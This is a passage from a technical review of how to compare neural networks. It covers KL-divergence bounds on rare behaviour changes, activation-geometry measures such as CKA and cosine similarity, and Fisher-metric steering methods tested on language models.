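A low average KL divergence rules out large changes on many prompts. Since the divergence is never negative, the share of prompts on which it reaches t nats is at most the average divided by t. An average of 0.0005 nats therefore rules out a 5-nat change on more than one prompt in 10,000, and a 0.05-nat change on more than one in 100. Ruling out a 5-nat change on one prompt in a million would require an average below 0.000005 nats.

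These limits apply to the true average, which developers have to estimate from a sample. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no affected prompts. A sample needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

A worst-case distance, the largest value over a set of prompts, would be 5 nats however rare the affected prompt was. Finding it requires checking every prompt in the set or proving a bound that covers them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, too many to check. A partial search can find a prompt on which two models disagree, but it can't rule one out. The theorems in Picozzi's paper don't solve this problem, because they start from average losses and so allow large errors on a small share of prompts.

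The worst-case distance between two models can be large even when the difference is harmless, as when one answers "yes" and the other "yep". Sorting replies into harmful and harmless before measuring the distance removes such differences, but it requires a reliable way to sort them.

### The choice of prompts decides the answer

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) defines the divergence between two models as an average over a stated distribution of prompts, which makes the role of the prompts explicit. Suppose the changed answer in the example appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The average distance between the same two models can then vary greatly depending on how often the prompts contain that phrase.

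| Prompts used | Share containing the phrase | Average KL (nats) | Largest KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 | 5 |
| Test set without the phrase | none | 0 | 0 |
| Test set built around the phrase | half | 2.5 | 5 |

Getting the same result from several samples doesn't solve the problem if the samples all come from one source. Kishino and colleagues found that different random sets of texts from the Pile gave very similar divergences, but they did not test other kinds of text. Mao and colleagues reproduced most of the distances between their image classifiers with coordinates based on as few as 10 to 50 images. Such a small sample is enough because common behaviour dominates the average, which also makes the average a poor guide to rare behaviour. For example, the BERT models discussed earlier did about equally well on ordinary test questions but very differently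 on a harder set.

Picozzi suggests auditing new checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of a model by comparing their tables on a fixed set of prompts. A safety audit would have to include requests where a change in the model's response would be dangerous. His prompts were sentence openings, topic templates and factual questions, so the agreement he found is not evidence that the models would refuse the same requests.

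## Do distances and shapes among activations say anything about behaviour?

Comparing outputs shows whether two networks behave alike, but not how either one arrives at its answers. To study that, many researchers treat each activation as a point in space, measure the distances between points, and look for clusters, curves and surfaces. But these distances and shapes depend on the coordinates used for the activations.

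### Same outputs, different neighbours

Suppose we have three activations, a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0) and c = (0, 2). The distance from a to b is 1 and from a to c is 2, so b is nearer to a. If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10 and divide the next layer's weights on that coordinate by 10, the next layer computes the same sums, so every output stays the same. But b is now at (10, 0), ten units from a, so c is nearer.

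Picozzi applied random stretches of this kind to language models. Similarity measures based on activations got steadily worse, while agreement between outputs stayed constant to machine precision.

Training doesn't choose coordinates at random. Most transformers divide an activation by its root mean square before passing it to a layer, which turns (1, 2) into (0.63, 1.26). Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 before this step gives (1.39, 0.28) instead. Dividing that coordinate's weight by 10 then leaves both coordinates' contributions at 22% of their original size. This percentage varies between activations, so no fixed change to the weights can correct it. But a rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged and preserves every distance and angle. Optimisers such as Adam, which treat each parameter separately, and weight decay, which penalises badly balanced weights, also favour some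 coordinates over others.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) examines which requirements on a two-layer linear network determine the distances between its hidden activations. The network multiplies an input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, the weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ give the same outputs, so the activations are almost arbitrary. But among the solutions with the lowest loss, those with the smallest total squared weights all have the same distances and angles between activations. The lowest-loss solutions that best withstand random noise in the weights also share the same distances and angles with each other, though their distances generally differ from those of the smallest-weight solutions. Requiring good accuracy on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't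 determine the distances at all.

Distances between a trained network's activations can contain information about the task, depending on how the network was trained. Whether a particular measurement does so has to be tested.

### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, x·y/(‖x‖‖y‖). It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Rotating or uniformly scaling all the vectors doesn't change it, but stretching one coordinate does. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a similarity of 0.98. If the next layer undoes the stretch, each activation still produces the same output as before, however much the two outputs differ. Adding the same vector to every activation also changes the angles, and a change to the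 next layer's bias can undo this.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that training can leave the scale of each coordinate arbitrary, even though cosine similarity depends on it. The paper studied linear models that recommend items by taking the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector. Recommendations stay the same if one coordinate is multiplied by a nonzero number in every user's vector and divided by that number in every item's vector. One common training penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, so it doesn't favour any scaling. In a model with as many coordinates as items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of 0. In a simulation with 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable scalings of the same trained model produced very different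 patterns of similarity.

A separate penalty on each matrix, similar to weight decay, makes the similarities unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique values are the best guide to similarity in meaning.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training objective. If training forces every item's vector to have length 1, as it does in the image and text model CLIP, a rescaling would break the constraint. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed their angles. His proof overlooks some exceptions. For example, a suitable rescaling turns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1 but a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0. Such exceptions are unlikely with many varied items. More importantly, his remedy applies only to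 models trained to make angles meaningful, and next-token training doesn't set that goal for a language model's hidden layers.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks, or two layers, on the same inputs. Put the activations of one network in a matrix X with one row per input, and subtract the mean from each column. The matrix K = XXᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of activations. If L is the same matrix for the other network, the linear version of the score is

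CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of dot products are proportional. As *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) recounts, CKA became popular because it reliably matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, while several other measures failed to do so.

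Rotation and uniform scaling leave the CKA score unchanged, and *POUR* (2025) proves that mild uneven stretching changes it only slightly. Strong stretching changes it more. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of the four activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) by 10 lowers their CKA with the originals from 1 to 0.71. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can lower the score of two networks with the same function nearly to 0. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), strong noise that the network ignores can reduce the CKA of otherwise identical activations to around √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions that matter and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, √(k/P) is 0.1.

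CKA can also be misleadingly high. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard score approaches 1, even for unrelated random numbers, when activations have many more coordinates than there are inputs. This happens because the random vectors are nearly perpendicular and equally long, so K and L both resemble the identity matrix. A test with 200 prompts and 4,096 coordinates would have this problem, but a corrected estimator fixes it. The paper also summarises work by Davari and colleagues, who found that CKA is sensitive to shifting a subset of the activations and that one can raise or lower it arbitrarily without changing what the network does. For example, moving all the activations of one class further from a decision boundary changes K but not the predicted class.

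A disagreement between similarity scores may be unrelated to function. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two models can rank all distances between inputs in the same order, and so give every input the same nearest neighbours, but still fail a test based on CKA.

High similarity is better evidence about outputs than low similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) used a different similarity measure and found that pairs scoring close to 1 almost always had an accuracy ratio above 0.95, as did many pairs with low scores. But models with equal accuracy can be wrong on different inputs. Braun and colleagues also point out that identical activations can support different functions, because later layers can use them differently. If one classifier's final weights are the negatives of another's, the two can have a CKA of 1 in the hidden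 layer and give opposite answers. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) therefore uses CKA only to describe the overall arrangement of activations and warns against treating it as a proxy for performing the same task.

### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point in it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, although it doesn't fit on a straight line. Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates don't alter this number, so the coordinate argument doesn't apply to it.

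It does apply to a common substitute, the number of principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most) needed to capture, say, 95% of the variance. The four activations in the CKA example need two components. After the stretch, the first coordinate accounts for 99% of the variance, so one component is enough.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both the intrinsic dimension and the dimension of the surrounding subspace are informative. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides when to break a line in fixed-width text, which requires keeping count of the characters in the current line. The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a curve, which has intrinsic dimension 1. The curve twists through a six-dimensional subspace that contains 95% of the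 variance.

The extra dimensions let the curve twist, which keeps neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay at similar lengths. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would need either very long vectors or very small gaps. The twisting curve also allows an attention head to compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve to align with the other.

The researchers learned this by studying the curve and the heads that use it. From the dimension alone, they would have known only that one quantity varies. A curve for the months of the year also has dimension 1, so the dimension doesn't identify the quantity, and it doesn't show whether later layers use the curve.

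### Clusters in low-dimensional plots

Activations can have thousands of coordinates, so researchers often plot just the first two or three principal components. Stretching the activations can make clusters appear or disappear in these plots. Suppose activations form two clusters, at −1 and 1 on the second coordinate, while the first coordinate varies within each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first principal component is the second coordinate, and a plot of it shows both clusters. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 makes it the first principal component instead. The clusters then overlap completely in the plot, although the network's outputs haven't changed.

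Braun and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights so that the hidden activations of 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class stayed the same for every training image, though the probabilities may have changed. In a stricter test, they used only changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding neurons that have no effect on later layers. Even with this restriction, they could produce distances between activations that no longer reflected the task.

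The experiment shows that a striking plot doesn't prove that the network uses the structure in it. Some plots of trained networks may still be meaningful, because ordinary training wouldn't produce elephant shapes.

### Curvature and distances along a surface

Rolling up a sheet of paper changes its shape in space, but not the distances between points measured along the paper. CKA is sensitive to this kind of bending. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) instead proposes comparing networks by distances along the surface their activations form, using a method called metric similarity analysis (MSA).

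For each input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the hidden activation with respect to the input's coordinates. The matrix G = JᵀJ gives the squared length, at the hidden layer, of a small change in the input. This is Euclidean length, unlike the Fisher length of the pullback metric. With a second network's matrix G′, one solves Gv = λG′v and computes

1 − √(λ_min/λ_max)

The average over inputs is the distance between the networks. It is 0 if each matrix is a multiple of the other.

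They trained small networks to sort points on a square into classes. Networks that start with small weights learn features suited to the task, while networks that start with large weights stay close to their random initial features. The two kinds looked similar in plots of principal components and under Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of points onto another and measures the mismatch, but MSA separated them clearly. The networks with small initial weights had pulled inputs towards the centres of their classes and stretched the space near the boundaries. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) also found stretching around the decision boundaries of a small network, which makes sense because outputs have to change quickly there.

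Rotating the activations or changing the coordinates of the inputs doesn't affect MSA, but stretching the activations does. If G is the identity matrix, multiplying the first hidden coordinate by 10 gives a matrix with 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The distance between the two versions is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, although their outputs are identical. MSA can detect differences in how networks learned that other measures miss, but a large distance doesn't necessarily mean that the networks behave differently. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino call MSA's relationship with outputs an open question. They also used the formula to compare Fisher metrics for the images that Stable Diffusion XL generates, where the choice of hidden coordinates has no effect.

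### What would count as evidence

A geometric description has to pass three tests before it supports a claim about behaviour. First, it should predict outputs on inputs not used to find it. Second, it should predict them better than a simple baseline, such as a random subspace of the same size. Third, altering the structure it describes should change the output as expected, with little effect on unrelated outputs.

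*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed a related standard for similarity scores. A score should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, such as its accuracy on altered data, and insensitive to changes that don't. The popular scores had different weaknesses, an older baseline did surprisingly well, and in some settings every score seemed to fail.

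Interventions also avoid the coordinate problem, because replacing one activation with another has the same effect on a model's answer whichever coordinates describe the activations.

### A counting curve and a misleading circle

The counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku passes these tests well. Gurnee and colleagues removed its six-dimensional subspace from an early layer, which raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size. They then took a text in which the next word, "aluminum", was too long for the 50-character line, and replaced the activation for the true count of 42 with the average activation for other counts. Changing only the subspace's six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

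The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the attention heads involved in counting also respond to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to code. Inserting it into the text diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break. The researchers tested 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and the few with a strong effect were mostly related to code. Strings that diverted more attention also tended to disrupt the line break more. The researchers describe the study as an existence proof, not a general recipe, because it took a lot of work and concerned a quantity they could measure exactly.

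The shape that activations form can be misleading about how a model computes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this even though its activations for month names form a circle, which might suggest that it moves six places around the circle.

The evidence for this came from copying part of the model's internal state between prompts. When given the relevant part of the state from "6+8=", the model tended to answer a question about months with February. Copying from a month question into an addition problem made the model give the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. The circle of months was present where the model read the month's name, but at the place and layer where it did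 the addition, the activations instead formed circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The circle of months was real and matched the structure of the task, but inferring the model's calculation from it would have been a mistake.

### Steering along a curve

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* argues that researchers need to understand the shapes that activations form to fully understand a network's computations, and that this knowledge will make AI more controllable and safer. Its main example is a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The model's activations for different car positions form a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moves the car smoothly over the hills, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve garbles the image or makes the car jump.

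Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted one curve to the average activations for each answer and another to the average output probabilities. They measured distances along the output curve using the Hellinger distance, which is proportional to Fisher length for small steps. The table shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlated with distances along the output curve.

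| Answers | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations for letters and ages are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that pass through the ages in order at roughly even intervals will have distances that correlate almost perfectly. The difference between two ages, which can be computed without the activations, would be a fairer baseline than straight-line distance.

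The interventions are stronger evidence. Moving along the activation curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the output probability through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any day. A linear change of coordinates keeps straight lines straight and maps each curve to the matching curve, so the contrast depends on the coordinates only through how the researchers fitted the curve. This supports using curves to control quantities whose order is known in advance. The claim about safety remains untested, since nobody has shown here that refusal or deception has a comparable shape.

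In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked whether improving the shape of a model's activations improves its behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to bring its activations closer to ideal circles for month questions, or to an ideal helix for counting characters. This training never used the model's answers. They then copied the improved part of the activations into the original model.

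| Model | Accuracy on month questions | Average line-break error (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 71.9% | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the shape only | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| Original with the improved shape copied in | 37.3% | 12.9 |

For questions about months, training on the shape worked about as well as training on the answers. For line breaks, it gave more than two thirds of the benefit. The gains extended to month questions with larger numbers than any in the training data. But copying in the improved circles helped no more than copying in a random subspace of the same size. Copying in the 16 directions with the largest changes in activations recovered most of the gain. Much of the improvement therefore came from changes outside the circles that the training targeted.

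The model uses the original counting curve for line breaks. Removing the three directions that contain the curve made the errors much larger, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. However, the fine-tuned model's higher accuracy did not come from a cleaner curve.

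## Can the Fisher metric predict what changing an activation will do?

Wurgaft and colleagues chose their steering paths by fitting curves to a model's activations. The pullback metric estimates the KL divergence that a small change to an activation will cause, and computing it requires no such fitting. Researchers also use the metric to find the change that achieves a chosen effect with the least KL divergence.

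### The step with the smallest KL divergence

Let h be an activation and φ(h) a target score, such as the log-odds of "runs" against "run" as the next word. Let q be the gradient of φ with respect to h, and G the pullback metric at h. A small step δ changes the score by about qᵀδ and moves the output by about ½δᵀGδ nats. The problem is then to

minimise ½δᵀGδ subject to qᵀδ = b

where b is the chosen change in the score. A Lagrange multiplier ν gives Gδ = νq, and the constraint fixes ν:

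δ = b G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

The resulting KL divergence is b²/(2qᵀG⁻¹q). G usually has no inverse, so researchers add a damping term αI and use δ ∝ (G + αI)⁻¹q, the natural gradient for activations. As with weights, the damping term depends on the choice of coordinates.

If G is the identity matrix, the best step is bq/‖q‖², which points along q. Steering along q therefore assumes that a step of a given length moves the output equally far, whatever the step's direction.

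Suppose instead that G = diag(100, 1), q = (1, 1) and b = 0.1. Both coordinates raise the score at the same rate, but a step in the first causes 100 times as much KL divergence as an equal step in the second.

| Step | δ | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Along q | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.126 |
| Damped, α = 100 | (0.034, 0.066) | 0.059 |
| Damped, α = 1 | (0.0019, 0.0981) | 0.0050 |
| Undamped | (0.0010, 0.0990) | 0.0050 |

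The undamped step moves almost entirely along the second coordinate and causes 25.5 times less divergence than the step along q, the largest ratio possible with eigenvalues of 100 and 1. If q were (1, 0), only changing the first coordinate would raise the score, and the two steps would be the same. The metric therefore helps only if q has components along eigenvectors of G with different eigenvalues.

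Most steering methods don't compute q at all. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), for example, adds the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts. Wang and colleagues, who developed FishBack, show that a fixed vector v causes

(vᵀGv)(qᵀG⁻¹q) / (qᵀv)²

times the minimum divergence. Such a vector can lose in two ways, by ignoring G and by differing from q. They describe these methods as assuming a flat metric, but they also note that any vector that changes the score is optimal for some choice of metric and gradient. Only steering along q itself strictly assumes G = I.

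### Steering at the final layer

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) works out the case of the final layer. Each token has a vector whose dot product with the activation is the token's logit. The metric is the covariance of these vectors under the model's probabilities. The paper's method, dual steering, adds the direction of a linear probe to the probability-weighted mean of the token vectors instead of adding it to the activation. For small steps, this is the formula above. For large steps, dual steering still gives the smallest KL divergence from the original output among all activations with the same probe score, provided a minimum exists.

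Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 0.6, "mother" 0.1 and "friend" 0.3, and that its three logits can vary freely. We steer until "mother" is as likely as "father". Ordinary steering lowers the "father" logit and raises the "mother" logit by the same amount, which gives probabilities of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38. The probability of "friend" rises by 8 percentage points, although the word has nothing to do with gender. Dual steering moves probability directly from "father" to "mother", which gives 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30.

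Park and colleagues prove that dual steering also preserves the off-target distribution best, under two assumptions. Activations with the same probe score must give the same probability for the concept, and the concept must divide every pair of words (such as father and mother, or uncle and aunt) in the same proportion. They call the first assumption stringent and say the second may not always hold.

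In practice, the undamped equation also has no solution if the model gives almost all its probability to "father" and "uncle", because the covariance then contains no direction that leads to "mother". Damping deals with this by first spreading probability over more words.

They tested the method on verb forms and on switching from English to French in the language model Gemma-3-4B, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. In a text ending with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", ordinary steering from "maintain" towards "maintains" temporarily gave a lot of probability to "to", while dual steering moved probability straight to the new verb forms. When they steered "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, ordinary steering made a picture containing both animals the top match for part of the way.

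Dual steering did better than ordinary steering on the total probability of the word pairs, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution and the change in that distribution's ranking. The change in ranking is the most independent test, because dual steering doesn't minimise it. Ordinary steering sometimes kept the off-target KL divergence low too, mostly when the steering vector was a difference between average activations, but the ranking could still shift.

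### FishBack at intermediate layers

Developers usually steer at earlier layers, where the metric also depends on the later layers. Wang and colleagues computed it exactly in GPT-2 Small and found it very uneven across directions. A measure of how many directions matter had medians of 18 to 131 out of 768, depending on the layer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 dimensions, they had to approximate the metric and found medians between 3 and 6.

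They steered verbs from the base form ("run") to one of three others ("runs", "running" or "ran"). In each context, they adjusted every method until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the two forms' combined probability, then compared the off-target KL divergence. The baselines were CAA, ActAdd (which uses a single pair of prompts), ITI (which uses probes on attention heads), ReFT (which trains its direction) and Representation Surgery (which fits an affine change to the activations). The table gives the median ratio of each baseline's off-target divergence to FishBack's, followed by the share of cases in which FishBack's was lower.

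| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42, 69% | 2.22, 69% | 1.77, 71% |
| ActAdd | 6.52, 94% | 3.50, 85% | 2.93, 85% |
| ITI | 2.01, 80% | 3.08, 78% | 3.61, 88% |
| ReFT | 2.67, 87% | 2.20, 71% | 1.93, 70% |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97, 81% | 2.75, 77% | 2.11, 75% |
| Steering along q | 1.30, 80% | 1.79, 70% | 2.45, 87% |
| Best baseline in each case | 1.25, 64% | 1.64, 64% | 1.49, 67% |

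The figures for the two larger models cover only their early and middle layers. The last row is a demanding comparison because the best baseline for each case was chosen after the results were known. FishBack still did better in about two thirds of cases. But in a quarter of the GPT-2 cases, the best baseline's divergence was at most three quarters of FishBack's.

The comparison with steering along q best isolates the effect of the metric, since the rest of the procedure is the same. However, it includes only cases where both methods reached the target. In Qwen3-8B, steering along q reached 23 to 36% of the targets, depending on the layer, and FishBack reached 68 to 75%.

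The step used in these tests also differs from the one the formula gives. To keep the score rising, Wang and colleagues fix the cosine between the step and q at 0.3 for GPT-2 and 0.5 for the larger models, and use (G + αI)⁻¹q only for the part of the step perpendicular to q. In the larger models, the formula's step had a median cosine of 0.68 to 0.87 with q, so the tested step is at a larger angle to q than the theory prescribes. The results support using the metric, but they aren't a direct test of the optimal step.

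The off-target score also has a gap, because it excludes all the listed verb forms and rescales the other tokens' probabilities to add up to one. The contexts were chosen so that the three most likely tokens were all listed verb forms, with at least 70% of the probability between them. The score therefore covers at most 30% of the original distribution, and it can't measure a switch from "maintains" to "builds". The stated justification for the score is that the verb forms have only a small share of the probability, which contradicts the rule for choosing contexts.

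Most of the advantage disappeared about three quarters of the way through the larger models. After correction for multiple testing, one of 18 comparisons was significant there in Llama and two of 18 in Qwen. At the earliest layers tested, the counts were 15 of 17 in Llama and 15 of 18 in Qwen. In GPT-2 Small, all 18 comparisons were significant at the deepest layer tested.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to a more even metric at late layers, which limits the possible gain. This explanation fits Qwen better than Llama. In Llama, the ratio of the largest to the smallest retained eigenvalue barely changed, from about 4,000 at the middle layer to 3,900 at the late one, but significant comparisons fell from 10 of 18 to one. A ratio of 3,900 would still allow a gain of up to about 975-fold. The position of q relative to the eigenvectors may matter more. At the late layers of both models,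 it predicted which cases still benefited, with rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.62. In GPT-2's deepest layer, the correlation was −0.41, which Wang and colleagues do not explain.

They also applied the final-layer metric at earlier layers without using the Jacobian to pull it back through the layers in between. In GPT-2 and Qwen, this caused 1.35 to 3.56 times as much off-target divergence as the pullback metric, so the metric needs to account for those layers.

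### Predicting the gain in advance

FishBack's comparisons show which method did better. Picozzi asked whether the metric can predict how much better. After confirming the formula for single small steps, he used G to predict how many times larger the divergence is for a step along q than for the damped step when both change the score equally. In the example with G = diag(100, 1), the predicted ratio is 25.3 for α = 1 and 2.2 for α = 100.

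He fixed each prediction before steering and obtained 3,515 usable measurements across 11 models, three objectives and three depths. The median ratio of measured to predicted advantage was 0.967. The slope of measured against predicted advantage on logarithmic scales was 0.982, where 1 would be perfect. The advantage averaged about 12-fold a quarter of the way through the models and 6.6-fold three quarters of the way through.

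As the steps grew, the measured advantage shrank relative to the predicted one in every model. It averaged 92%, 86% and 76% of the prediction at his three step sizes, which he labels 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10. At the largest size, a predicted tenfold advantage would therefore average about 7.6-fold.

The metric's direction seems more robust than the divergence it predicts. Wang and colleagues used small artificial softmax models where they could compute the best step exactly. Their steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the length for which their theory guarantees an accurate KL estimate, yet the median cosine between the metric's direction and the exact one was still at least 0.997. One can also recompute the metric along the way. When Picozzi did this for both methods on 216 prompts, the paths that used the metric accumulated 11 to 127 times less divergence on average. Accumulated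 divergence here is the sum of the divergences between successive steps, not the divergence between the start and the end.

### Truthfulness, sycophancy and facts

Some of his objectives are more relevant to safety. The truthfulness score was the log-odds of a true statement about a capital city against a false one, and the sycophancy score was the log-odds of an honest continuation against a flattering one. He steered two small chat models, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, and measured the KL divergence on unrelated neutral prompts. For the same average change in the score, steering with the metric caused 30 to 190 times less divergence than steering along q for truthfulness, and 8 to 74 times less for sycophancy.

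A 20-question multiple-choice check showed no difference between the two methods, even though their off-target divergences differed 36- to 50-fold in Qwen2. Each question is worth five percentage points, so the check could easily miss a small effect. The divergences may also have been too small to matter. For example, if one method causes a divergence of 0.0005 nats and the other 0.00001, the divergences differ 50-fold, but by Pinsker's inequality neither method can change the probability of any outcome by more than 1.6 percentage points.

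The metric also helped with steering vectors that work on new prompts. Picozzi computed a single vector from four prompts per objective and applied it to eight others. The average score rose in all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength, and the divergence on a set of reference texts was 2.9 to 6.3 times lower than when steering along q. The changes were small. The strongest vectors raised the log-odds by 0.2 on the original prompts, enough to turn a 50% preference into 55%. The smallest average rise on new prompts was 0.013, which would turn 50% into 50.3%. Picozzi matched the two methods' effects on the original prompts but not on the new ones, where they may have differed.

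Editing facts requires larger changes. In GPT-2, he raised the log-odds of 30 new facts by 5 each, and using the metric reduced the divergence on other tokens by a factor of about 10.6. In GPT-2-XL, he raised each new fact to a probability of 50% and measured the effect on unrelated prompts. The median divergence was 0.87 nats with the metric, and 3.70 and 1.22 nats for two versions without it. Even 0.87 nats is a large disturbance. His editing system mostly avoids it with a separate rule that applies an edit only if the prompt names the edited fact's subject, so the system's perfect score for leaving other facts unchanged depends heavily on that rule.

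### Removing features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an activation into a few features from a large dictionary. Interpretability researchers often study a feature by setting it to zero to see what changes. Picozzi did this 303 times with 57 features in the middle of Pythia-410M, and compared the KL divergence with ½ΔhᵀGΔh, where Δh is the resulting change in the activation. The rank correlation was 0.997, compared with 0.896 when the feature's activation strength was used as the predictor.

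These interventions are a good test of the formula because each removed a whole feature instead of making an arbitrarily small change. But for a single feature, running the model once without it gives the exact divergence, so the estimate is useful mainly for screening many features or choosing which to change.

He also tested whether the metric identifies selective features, whose removal mostly affects a chosen set of tokens. He scored each feature by dividing its squared estimated effect on those tokens by the predicted divergence. This score had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the share of the total probability change that fell on those tokens, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching, a standard method that multiplies a feature's activity by a gradient. Attribution patching was better at predicting the size of the effect, with a correlation of 0.987 compared with 0.525 for the metric-based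 score, so ranking features by selectivity can miss those with the most influence on refusal.

### What a lower KL divergence leaves open

These methods minimise KL divergence, which is also what the tests mostly measure. For small enough steps, no other step that changes the score equally can have a lower total divergence, so part of the gain follows from the construction. Wang and colleagues accept this, and argue that testing three verb forms is enough because the theorem covers every concept. Experiments are needed to show how large the gain is, whether it survives at practical step sizes and whether it appears in the off-target part of the divergence. The evidence on those questions is good for small changes to the next token. The theorem can't show that the same holds for refusal or honesty, which a model expresses over many tokens and in many wordings.

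A small change to the next token's probabilities can alter a long answer. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" 1% of the time. A divergence of 0.005 nats can raise this to 2.3%, and the rest of the reply depends on how it begins. If the steering continues at every token, the divergences also add up over the reply.

Off-target divergence can also be low when the target is the wrong one. If a probe for honesty actually detects confident phrasing, steering with the metric would make the model sound more confident, change very little else, and score well. Raising the log-odds of true statements about capital cities has a similar problem, since a model can get capitals right and still mislead a user about something else.

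Of these papers, Picozzi's comes closest to evaluating whole responses. His truthfulness and sycophancy scores add up the log-odds over every token of a prepared continuation, and his test with reference texts feeds the model a fixed text and adds up the divergence at each token. Both cover more than one token, but the model never continues from its own words. For the edits in GPT-2-XL, Picozzi also reports a fluency score, which was 3.84 with the metric and 3.74 and 3.80 without it. Park and colleagues and Wang and colleagues score only the distribution over the next token or the matching image. A more direct test would steer a chat model to the same refusal rate with and without the metric, let it write complete replies to harmless requests, and have graders compare the quality of the replies without knowing which method produced each one.
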